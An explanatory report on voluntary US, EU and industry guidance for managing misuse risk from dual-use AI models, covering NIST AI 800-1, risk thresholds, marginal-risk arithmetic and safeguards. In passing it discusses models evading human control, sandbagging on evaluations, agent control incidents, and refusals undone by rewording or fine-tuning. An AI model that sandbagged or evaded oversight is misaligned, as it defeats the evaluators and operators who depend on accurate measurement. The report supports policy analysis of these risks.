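# Voluntary Guidance for Dual-Use AI Models: Risk Categories, Safeguards and Enforcement

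## What dual-use foundation models are and who writes guidance for them

A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are obvious candidates, because a model that can find a bug in a student's program can also help an attacker find a vulnerability in a hospital's network. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published a lot of advice and many promises about how developers should assess and limit these risks. Most of this guidance is voluntary, so its value depends on whether outsiders can find out what a company does and whether the company faces consequences when it falls short.

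### The definition, and the trouble with counting parameters

The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Developers train a foundation model on a broad body of data, and they or others then adapt it to many different jobs. In export control, "dual-use" has long meant goods with both civilian and military uses. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) explains that the term is used more loosely in AI, where people call foundation models dual-use because they can do both good and harm.

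Under the order, a dual-use foundation model has these features:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting held-back parts of the data and needs no human labels.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to perform at a high level, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health and safety.

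The order lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyber-attacks; and evading human control through deception.

The definition is based on what a model can do, so a model meets it even if its developer ships it with safeguards meant to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. Otherwise, a developer could take a model out of the category by training it to refuse harmful requests. Models trained this way will often comply once an attacker rewords the request or adds some text to it, according to the main US guideline on the subject, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually cited as NIST AI 800-1. The guideline was written by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then an office of the National Institute of Standards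 and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency.

The parameter count is the weak part of the definition. More parameters often make a model better, as do more and better training data and more computing power, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute treated all of these as rough heuristics with an uncertain relationship to what a model can do and how people might misuse it. The institute noted that many smaller, specialised models also lend themselves to harmful misuse, although it left them outside the guideline. A very large model, meanwhile, may add little danger, because causing mass harm usually takes a chain of tasks and a model helps with only some of them. A would-be poisoner still needs materials, equipment and a way to distribute the poison, and may already have tools that work better than a chatbot. The institute therefore applied its guideline to marginal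 risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. Its statement of scope keeps the order's test of dangerous performance and puts the number of parameters in a footnote.

Biden's order required developers of these models to report to the government, and it based that duty on training compute rather than parameter count. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a small model trained on genomes could be as worrying as a large one trained on the web.

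Dropping the parameter count, however, makes it harder to tell which models the guidance covers. Anyone with a model's specifications can look up its parameter count, but finding a dangerous capability requires tests, which are expensive and still immature. Deciding whether a model is covered therefore takes much of the risk assessment that the guidance recommends. The developer is usually the first to know whether its model is covered, and may be the only one who knows.

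### Guidance, commitments, safety frameworks and statutes

Four kinds of document set out what developers should do about all this, and people often run them together.

*Voluntary guidance* consists of published recommendations that developers are not legally required to follow and have not promised to follow. NIST AI 800-1, for example, lists seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it, and leaves organisations to meet them "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate".

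A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a named company, often made at a government's request, with no penalty written into it. The best-known example is the set of promises that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. A company can break such a promise, though the wording may be loose enough to make a breach hard to prove.

A *safety framework* is a company's own statement of how it will assess severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. These frameworks tend to be more specific than anything a government has obtained from companies, but the company that wrote a framework can also change it.

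A *statute* binds a company whether or not the company agrees, and only a legislature can change it. An example is the European Union's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models.

In practice the four descriptions overlap. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed mainly to publishing their own safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. An executive order fits none of the four descriptions well. It directs federal agencies, and Biden's also placed that reporting duty on companies under an older statute, the Defense Production Act. Yet the next president can cancel an executive order.

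### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information on whether a company follows the guidance or keeps its own promises. Verification means checking a company's statements against evidence the company does not control. Enforcement means penalizing a company that does not do what it promised or was told to do.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement can each happen without the other two. For example, a company might promise to let outside experts attack every new model before release. If a charity reads the document published with each model and counts how often the company reports such a test, that is monitoring alone, because the charity relies on the company's own reports and the company faces no consequence for skipping a test. If nobody keeps count, but an auditor once obtains the experts' own logs and confirms that one particular model was tested,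 that is verification alone. Nobody monitors the next release, and a bad finding would have had no consequence. If a government department cancels its contract with the company because of a rumour that it skipped a test, that is enforcement without monitoring or verification, and the department may have punished a company that kept its promise.

The distinction matters when reading NIST AI 800-1, because most of the monitoring and enforcement it discusses is aimed at people other than developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted developers, hosting platforms and app stores to monitor users for signs of misuse, and government agencies to enforce the law against those who misuse models. It offered much less on checking the developers themselves. The guidance's seventh objective, disclosure, would give outsiders something to monitor. The institute also wrote that a community of third-party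 evaluators and auditors helps to keep developers accountable, but the role it described for them includes no right to see anything inside a company.

The institute accepted that where the science is too immature for a developer to achieve an objective fully, the practices it recommends may only make progress towards it. This concession is sensible, but it means that even an auditor with full access could not always determine whether a company follows the guideline.

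### From the 2023 commitments to the White House Accord

| Date | Event | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make promises on safety, security and trust at the White House | Commitment |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Commitment to publish safety frameworks |
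| 26 July 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute publishes the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 | Guidance |
| 15 January 2025 | The institute publishes the second draft | Guidance |
| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Change of name and mandate |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Commitment |

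The United States has thus moved from voluntary commitments to an order and back to voluntary commitments. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the Accord as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The 2023 commitments also fit that description, but the Accord goes further on internal controls and audits.

The federal government also changed its vocabulary that week, which can confuse anyone looking for the documents. It now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The new term refers to present-day AI systems, so a reader can substitute "AI" throughout. Some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although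 most of its published work still carries the older name.

The centre's mandate has changed little since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as serving as industry's main point of contact in government, developing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The list includes no power to compel a test, demand a document or fine anyone. The centre can monitor, and it can verify with a company's cooperation, but enforcement would have to come from elsewhere.

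The G7 countries also published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes advice on evaluations and safeguards. In the United States, NIST wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

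The 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1 deals only with deliberate misuse by people, not accidental harm, even though the definition it borrows mentions models that evade human control. The newer text from NIST, NSA and CISA addresses "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, it doesn't count as a control incident, because somebody did instruct it. The agencies also recommend partnering with independent outside auditors and notifying the government of incidents. These are steps towards verifying and monitoring what the developer does, but companies can decline both.

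### Where NIST AI 800-1 stands

NIST AI 800-1 has not got past its second public draft. Biden's order directed NIST to write guidelines for developers within 270 days, and the first draft appeared on the last day. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it. The second draft added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on that draft until 15 March 2025. Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out. The process continued, since the draft also rests on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, and the comment period ran in full under the new administration.

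By early December 2026, almost 21 months after the comment period closed, NIST's news list for the centre showed neither a final version of the guideline nor a withdrawal. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* page on the guideline records it as "processing consultation" from the day comments closed. NIST staff still regarded it as usable in the summer of 2025, when a concept paper on security controls for AI named "Draft NIST AI 800-1" among its building blocks, as ExecutiveGov reported. NIST still had the second draft on its list of current drafts in March 2026, but this is weak evidence that work on it was continuing, because the list also included the superseded first draft and papers from as far back as 2019.

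The centre has moved on to narrower subjects. The "NIST AI 800" series continued with 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmark tests; 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations; and 800-4, on systems after deployment. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, which is roughly how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

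The number of the uplift draft, SP 2400-801, may be a clue to NIST's plans for its misuse guideline, 800-1. NIST has begun moving its AI documents into a new series, and in November it released its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, formerly NIST AI 100-2, as the draft SP 2400-102 (NIST, 2026). If the same numbering rule applies across the series, 800-1 would have become 801. NIST has not announced that the uplift draft replaces the guideline, but the numbering suggests that it either regards the draft as the guideline's successor or no longer intends to use that number for a revised version. A document on uplift would in any case mainly cover risk measurement, which is one of the seven objectives, and leave the guidance on safeguards, security and disclosure as it was in the 2025 draft.

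NIST AI 800-1 is probably dormant. The centre has not formally dropped it, but there is no public sign that anyone is finishing it. The draft is still useful for assessing companies because it sets out in unusual detail what a US agency thought developers should do about misuse. A company assessed against it can fairly reply that NIST never finalised the text, though a final version would have been just as voluntary.

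## Risk categories and risk assessment in the guidance

The main guidance documents differ on which risks developers should assess. In NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute named mass-casualty weapons, cyber-attacks and abusive sexual imagery. The companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 agreed to test for a somewhat different set of dangers, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixteen companies at Seoul promised to manage "severe risks", but the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not list them. The EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has the longest list.

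| Risk | NIST AI 800-1 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological | Not named | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Cyber-attack | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
| Evasion of human control | Only in the definition of a dual-use model | Only self-replication | Not named | Named, as loss of control |
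| Abusive imagery | Named | Not named | Not named | Only as an example |
| Manipulation | Not named | Not named | Not named | Named |

All of these documents let developers assess risks beyond those listed. Omissions still matter, because a company can ignore an unlisted risk and claim to have followed the document.

The White House list leaves out nuclear weapons, manipulation and abusive imagery, but includes some items that the NIST draft lacks, such as bias and a model's ability to control physical systems. The companies also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, which may reduce some deception but doesn't measure how persuasive a model is. Where the promises are about particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023, so they never covered GPT-4.

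At Seoul, the companies reserved the right to choose which risks to cover, while governments were a little more specific. When the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* cites AI that helps people build biological and chemical weapons as an example. However, the agreement was between governments and did not require companies to test for any risks.

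Companies that sign the EU Code must always assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks that their model might pose, and are meant to consider many examples, including abusive imagery. A risk on this second list counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Abusive imagery may well fail the first condition, because much weaker models can produce it. This condition keeps the Code focused on the most advanced models, but it also means that abuse that is already common can get less attention than harms that are still hypothetical. By contrast, the U.S. AI Safety Institute deliberately covered both current and future harms.

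The NIST draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it gives developers little advice on models that are good at evading human control. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy accepted this focus but asked NIST for a companion document on loss of control and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The advice on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA has since filled part of this gap.

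The draft excludes accidents, but in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse the institute suggested that organisations may also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for that sentence to be more prominent. The center expected a significant share of cases to involve well-meaning people, since most users do not intend harm. For example, a model might describe a toxic substance as harmless.

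There is good reason to assess accidents separately from attacks, because as a model's scientific advice becomes more accurate, it probably causes fewer accidents but becomes more useful to an attacker. A single score would hide these opposing changes. This reasoning supports two assessments, but the NIST draft provides for only one. The EU Code covers both "attacks or accidents" in its entry on weapons.

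### Objective 1: from a forecast to an estimate of risk

Under the first of the NIST draft's seven objectives, a developer identifies possible misuse before it builds the model. Suppose that a company is planning a new model and worries that criminals will use it for online fraud. (Fraud is a convenient example because the numbers are easy to follow. The institute mentioned it only in passing.)

The company first forecasts what the model will be able to do. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the institute recommended looking at "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably have similar capabilities. The company would find out how often criminals use them for fraud, how much they help, and how well their safeguards work. It should prefer proxies that many people have used and studied, but it can also learn from less capable models, because if one already helps fraudsters, the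 new model probably will too.

This method works best when the new model is a small step beyond existing ones. A company well ahead of its competitors has no close proxy, even though its model most needs a good forecast. The institute treated the distance between the proxy and the planned model as a source of uncertainty. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards, the company should consider measuring capabilities more often during development and planning for more mitigations. It could also let outside experts experiment with unfinished versions of the model.

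Next, the company writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for which task, how, and with what harm. One profile for fraud might describe a small criminal group that has to find targets, write to them, keep up a conversation, obtain a payment and move the money. The model would help a lot with the writing and conversation but hardly at all with moving the money. A state that uses fraud to raise funds would need a separate profile, because it has more staff and can use the same capability differently.

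For chemical and biological misuse, the institute suggested separate profiles for organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and people with little expertise or money. A model that tells an expert nothing new may still help a novice. The institute noted that government agencies know things about threat actors that companies don't, so a company working alone may have trouble writing realistic profiles.

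Finally, the company estimates the risk for each profile, based on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It should consider how many people want to cause the harm and what already hinders them. It should also keep a record comparing its past predictions with what happened after earlier models were released, where it can get that information. This record would be very useful to outsiders, because a company's estimates deserve more trust if its earlier ones were roughly right.

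### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The institute asked developers to estimate marginal risk, so the company needs to compare fraud with the model to fraud without it. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. Without the model, 1% succeed, which gives 10 successful frauds. With the model, 3% succeed, which gives 30. The marginal risk is therefore 20 cases a year:

(1,000 × 3%) − (1,000 × 1%) = 20

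Counting all 30 frauds would overstate the model's effect, since 10 would have happened anyway. The success rate alone can understate the effect if the model also makes fraud cheaper, leading criminals to attempt it more often. With 2,000 attempts, 60 would succeed and the marginal risk would be 50. For this reason, the institute recommended considering changes in scale, frequency and cost. For simplicity, the rest of the example keeps the number of attempts at 1,000 and treats every fraud as equally harmful.

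Now suppose another company releases a second model, and 4% of attempts with it succeed, or 40 a year. That is 10 more than with the first model and 30 more than with no such models. The institute's wording suggests using the smaller number, because it included "existing models" among the alternatives that developers should take into account.

One objection is that this moving baseline hides growing risk. For example, every company might accept up to 15 extra cases a year. The first model would exceed that limit, but if its developer released it anyway, the baseline would rise for every other company and the second model would pass. So would six more models that each raised the success rate by one percentage point. By then 10% of attempts would succeed, ten times the original rate, although only the first release had exceeded the limit.

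The reply is that 10 is the right figure for the second company's decision. If the first model remains available, criminals will use it, so withholding the second model prevents 10 frauds rather than 30. The first model adds 20 cases and the second adds 10, so the total rise of 30 is still visible as long as someone adds up the increments, and the same is true of any longer series of models.

This seems correct as far as it goes, but the first model's developer might withdraw it or add filters that stop most fraud. The second model's marginal risk would then climb towards 30, even though the model itself hadn't changed, and an estimate from release day would be badly out of date. The institute did recommend updating estimates when such changes make people more vulnerable. Somebody also has to keep the running total, and a company that is responsible only for its own releases has little reason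 to do so. The simplest remedy is for developers to publish both numbers. The 10 helps decide whether to release one more model, and the 30 helps decide how much banks should spend on prevention or whether the limit of 15 was too generous.

The EU Code makes this kind of drift harder. It lets a signatory skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The signatory also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it usually can't point to a competitor's closed model and argue that the risk already exists. In the fraud example, the second model would probably need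 its own full assessment because it is more capable than the first.

Even so, the Code applies the logic of marginal risk in one place. It doesn't require signatories to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Objective 2: deciding on mitigations in advance

Once the company has its estimates, under Objective 2 it should match each worrying capability it expects with the mitigations it would need, and explain why those would be enough. The company concerned about fraud might decide before training that if the model at least doubles the success rate of scams, the company will launch it only with a filter for scam messages and stricter checks on new accounts.

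The institute also wanted companies to plan for the time and staff this takes. A filter might need months of research, and a company that discovers this shortly before launch will be tempted to release the model without the filter. The plan should therefore cover testing before release, how the company will decide on deployment, and concrete steps to take if the mitigations prove inadequate.

Planning early is useful partly because a company has less incentive to resist a delay before training, when it can still build one into the schedule. After training, it has spent the money, its competitors may be about to release their own models, and the people who would have to order the delay may have promised customers a date.

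But a plan under Objective 2 can be quite vague and still follow the draft. The company weighs costs and benefits and considers the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". It can revise the plan if its tolerance changes, which the institute said might happen, for example, if expected benefits increase.

### Practice 4.1: measuring what the model can do

The company can start testing its forecast once the model is partly trained. In Practice 4.1, the institute recommended evaluating capabilities during training, after training, and when the model becomes part of a product. A model that can only write text may become more dangerous when somebody connects it to email and a web browser.

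The institute suggested starting with cheap, automated tests, which are mainly useful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, a model that can't write a coherent message in the target's language can't keep up a long conversation with a fraud victim, so the company can stop testing for that capability. Passing the test shows much less, because writing a good message is only one step in a fraud. If the result is worrying or unclear, the company uses slower and more precise tests.

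One such test is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. To avoid defrauding real victims, the company could recruit volunteers who agree to receive deceptive messages at some point in the next few months, and count how many of them enter details on a dummy payment page. The institute called this a safe proxy, a task that needs the same skills as the misuse but doesn't cause the harm.

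When a model fails a test, the result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. The institute therefore recommended elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model by improving the prompts, adding software that lets it use tools or work in steps, or fine-tuning it (training it further on the task). If criminals could put in more effort than the testers did, the company should allow for that when it interprets the results. It should also check whether the test questions were in the training data, since the model may have memorised the answers.

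The EU Code is stricter on elicitation. Signatories' elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, and they must minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Practice 4.1 contains no recommendation on sandbagging, which is consistent with a guideline about human misuse. The omission is still serious, because a model that hides its abilities would make every measurement of misuse risk less reliable.

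Marginal risk is also harder to measure when the baseline changes with each release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs roughly 420 attempts in each group to distinguish a success rate of 4% from one of 1%, and about 5,300 to distinguish 4% from 3%. A company that compares its new model only with the previous one, using a few hundred attempts, will therefore usually find no significant difference. It could do this for every release and never detect the rise from 1% to 10%. This is a second reason to test against a group that has no model.

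Some tests are themselves dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that developers might feel pressure to confirm in a laboratory that a model's biological advice works, and that the guidance could lead to more hazardous experiments. NIST had already noted that organisations typically find safe proxies more valuable than close imitations of the misuse. The center wanted NIST to go further and tell developers not to carry out close imitations that involve dangerous pathogens.

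The institute acknowledged that much of this evidence is weak. Good performance on one task may not carry over to a seemingly similar one, and a model that seems dangerous in an inexpensive test may not be dangerous in a realistic one. The institute recommended comparing test results with what happened after similar models were released. For example, if fraud hardly rose after the release of an earlier model with the same score, the score is less alarming. This comparison is limited by the available fraud data, which is incomplete because victims and banks don't report every case.

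### The Seoul pledge and company thresholds

These measurements do not determine how much risk is too much. The Seoul commitments address that question more directly than the NIST draft does. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so.

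The companies agreed to develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve this, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to the UK government, they were to publish all this in safety frameworks before the AI summit in France in early 2025.

This promise is strong on paper because it covers development as well as release, but each company sets its own thresholds. The companies agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a company can keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, and nobody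 at Seoul was responsible for rejecting such a threshold.

Most safety frameworks express thresholds in terms of capabilities, because companies can test a capability before release much more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm. In the fraud example, "no more than 15 extra cases a year" is a risk threshold. The company can't check it until the model has been on sale for a year, and perhaps not even then. Before release, the company can check a capability threshold such as "the model at least doubles the success rate in a controlled trial". However, a capability threshold doesn't reflect how many criminals there are or how well banks defend themselves.

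OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each category of risk that OpenAI tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. One threshold in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use mass-casualty weapons. Whether a model reaches such thresholds depends heavily on how the company itself interprets words like "significantly".

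Both of those versions also had a provision that resembles the moving baseline. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards in a similar situation, because it would then add little to the risk. This reasoning is the same as in the fraud example, where the second company adds only 10 cases, and has the same problem.

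The EU Code turns the approach into requirements. For each of the four risks that signatories must always assess, they must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories still choose where the tiers lie, but they must justify how their use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for mistakes such as weak elicitation. They may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. This is close to the Seoul pledge, except that signatories send their frameworks and the reasons for their decisions to the EU's AI Office.

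### Should NIST have set thresholds?

The NIST draft contains no thresholds and refers instead to each organisation's risk tolerance. If two companies' tests both show 20 extra frauds a year, a company that tolerates 25 could release its model while one that tolerates 15 delays. Both would have followed the guideline, provided that they document how they reached their decisions.

The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to decide which levels of risk are unacceptable before they measure anything. This is a modest request, because NIST wouldn't have to choose the threshold. It would stop a company from looking at its results first and then setting its tolerance just above the measured risk. The Johns Hopkins center made a more specific request, that the appendix on chemical and biological misuse link mitigations to levels of risk or harm.

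*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would take the decision away from companies. NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The plan is based on the official hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The AI hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

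The SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, pushed in the other direction in its 2024 comments on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. It wanted the institute to give technical guidance where it could and to label practices "aspirational" where such guidance was lacking. It also worried that overly broad or unrealistic expectations could expose companies to undue legal risk. A court or regulator might treat a voluntary recommendation as the normal standard of care, even if nobody yet knows how to carry it out. The second draft includes a general warning about the state of the science but doesn't label individual practices as aspirational.

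The SIIA's point holds for measurement. If a test can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 3% from one of 4%, a government threshold of 3.5% would be falsely precise. Nuclear hazard levels would also be hard to apply to AI, because a facility's hazard depends largely on a known quantity of material, whereas a model's capabilities can change when someone connects it to better tools.

Immature science is a weaker argument against the Center for AI Policy's proposal. A company that can't measure a risk precisely can still write down in advance which result would make it delay a release, and what it would do if the result were unclear. If it later finds that it set the threshold in the wrong place, the Seoul text already allows it to change its approach, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. NIST could have recommended the same without choosing a single number, and outsiders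 could then have compared what a company did with what it had written down.

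## Safeguards, security and red-teaming in the guidance

A company can still release a model with a dangerous capability if it can stop most people from misusing it. In the fraud example, the new model would add 20 successful frauds a year. Suppose the company tolerates at most 8. It adds a filter for scam messages and stricter checks on new accounts, and its tests suggest that together they stop 80% of the added frauds, which leaves 4. That seems well below its limit, but only if the 80% estimate is accurate and remains so after criminals start looking for ways around the filter.

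The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that such figures are uncertain. In NIST AI 800-1, it described safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and noted that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate under real-world conditions.

### Six families of safeguards

An appendix to the draft sorts possible safeguards into six categories. The safeguards a company can rely on depend heavily on whether it keeps the model's weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers or lets anyone download them.

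| Family | Examples | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to training | Filtering the data, training the model to refuse | Stay in the model, but others can train them away |
| Detection and blocking | Filters on requests and answers, account bans | Users can run the model without them |
| Limits on access | Vetted users, restricted features, withdrawing the model | No longer work |
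| Staged release | Giving defenders access before everyone else | Over, though flaws already fixed stay fixed |
| Work with others in the supply chain | Screening orders for DNA, repairing vulnerable software | Still works |
| Halting development | Delaying a model that the company can't make safe | Too late |

Safeguards added through training are the only ones inside the model itself, so a downloaded copy still has them, but anyone with the weights may be able to remove them with further training. Refusals are probably the easiest to undo, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge and the attacker only has to change how it responds. If the company filtered that knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it. The institute also listed training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, but warned that mitigations vary widely in effectiveness.

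Filtering training data has drawbacks. The institute's appendix on chemical and biological misuse notes that a model may still perform well on agents missing from that data, because skills carry over from one area of biology to another. Filtering can also hinder researchers who have legitimate uses for the same knowledge.

Detection and blocking usually means running a second program that reads requests and answers and stops the ones that look like misuse. Misuse is especially hard to recognize when it involves cyber-attacks. The institute's examples were an attacker who presents a phishing email as ordinary outreach and one who asks for each part of a malicious program separately. A company can't block all such requests without also blocking honest programmers. It can learn more by watching an account for longer, although a security researcher's account may look much like a criminal's.

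Someone who downloads a model can run it without installing the filter. For downloadable models, the institute could suggest only that developers find ways to learn about misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions modified for harmful purposes.

Access limits can be more precise than a filter. For chemistry and biology, the institute sketched a system of tiered access. A user who wants help with a literature review might need only a basic identity check. One who wants help troubleshooting a laboratory procedure might also have to prove that they work for a recognised institution. Help with spreading a harmful agent would be highly restricted.

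Staged release uses such limits to give defenders a head start. A company whose model is good at finding software flaws could first offer it to verified organisations, so they can fix their systems before attackers get access. The institute cautioned that many organisations are slow to install patches and that some old systems can no longer receive them. A head start of a few weeks would therefore help a large software company much more than a hospital with outdated equipment.

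Working with other organizations can reduce harm even from models an AI company doesn't control. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, they can stop a would-be poisoner whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. A bank that gets better at spotting fraud is likewise better protected whichever model the fraudster uses. However, an AI company can encourage such measures but can't carry them out alone.

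The last family is headed "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk", but the text underneath is milder, describing changes to the development plan that "may be appropriate", including a delay if necessary. At Seoul, by contrast, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering an open model

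Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed material related to cyber-attacks from the training data of a model that it planned to let anyone download. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did this so the release wouldn't exceed what freely available models can already do. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in and compared the two on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

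| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. Without it, the new model would have improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points, so the filtering prevented about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason the effect wasn't larger is that hacking depends on general programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of fields, including coding. A model that gets better at understanding and repairing software tends to get better at breaking it, even if it sees few examples of attacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described the same problem for biology.

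Whether 81% is a good result depends on the baseline. The released version seems to add little risk compared with DeepSeek's model, while the unfiltered version would have been ahead of it, so Moonshot achieved its aim by that standard. But the released model is far more useful to an attacker than Kimi K3. As in the fraud example, the baseline has moved, and Moonshot's release looks modest because of DeepSeek's.

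The choice is also permanent, because nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that the cyber capabilities of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most useful further test would measure how much extra training on cyber-attack material it takes to bring the released model back up to 90.5%. If a criminal group could complete that training in a weekend, the filtering would offer little protection.

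Public weights help with verification because outsiders can test the released model's capabilities without asking Moonshot. They can't test the unfiltered version, so they can't measure how much the filtering reduced those capabilities.

### Objective 3: protecting the weights

If a company keeps its weights private, a thief can undo most of its safeguards. Someone who runs a stolen copy of the fraud model doesn't have to get past the filter or the account checks. In the worst case, the copy reaches every fraudster early in the year and all 20 added cases return. If the chance of such a theft is 10%, the expected number of added frauds rises from 4 to 5.6:

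(90% × 4) + (10% × 20) = 5.6

Under Objective 3, the company estimates the risk of model theft and then reduces it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended considering who might want the weights and how skilled they are, how well the company follows established security standards, and whether an employee might steal the model or help an outsider do so. The company can also hire people to try to break in. This tests the company's network, whereas the red-teaming in Practice 4.2 tests the model's safeguards.

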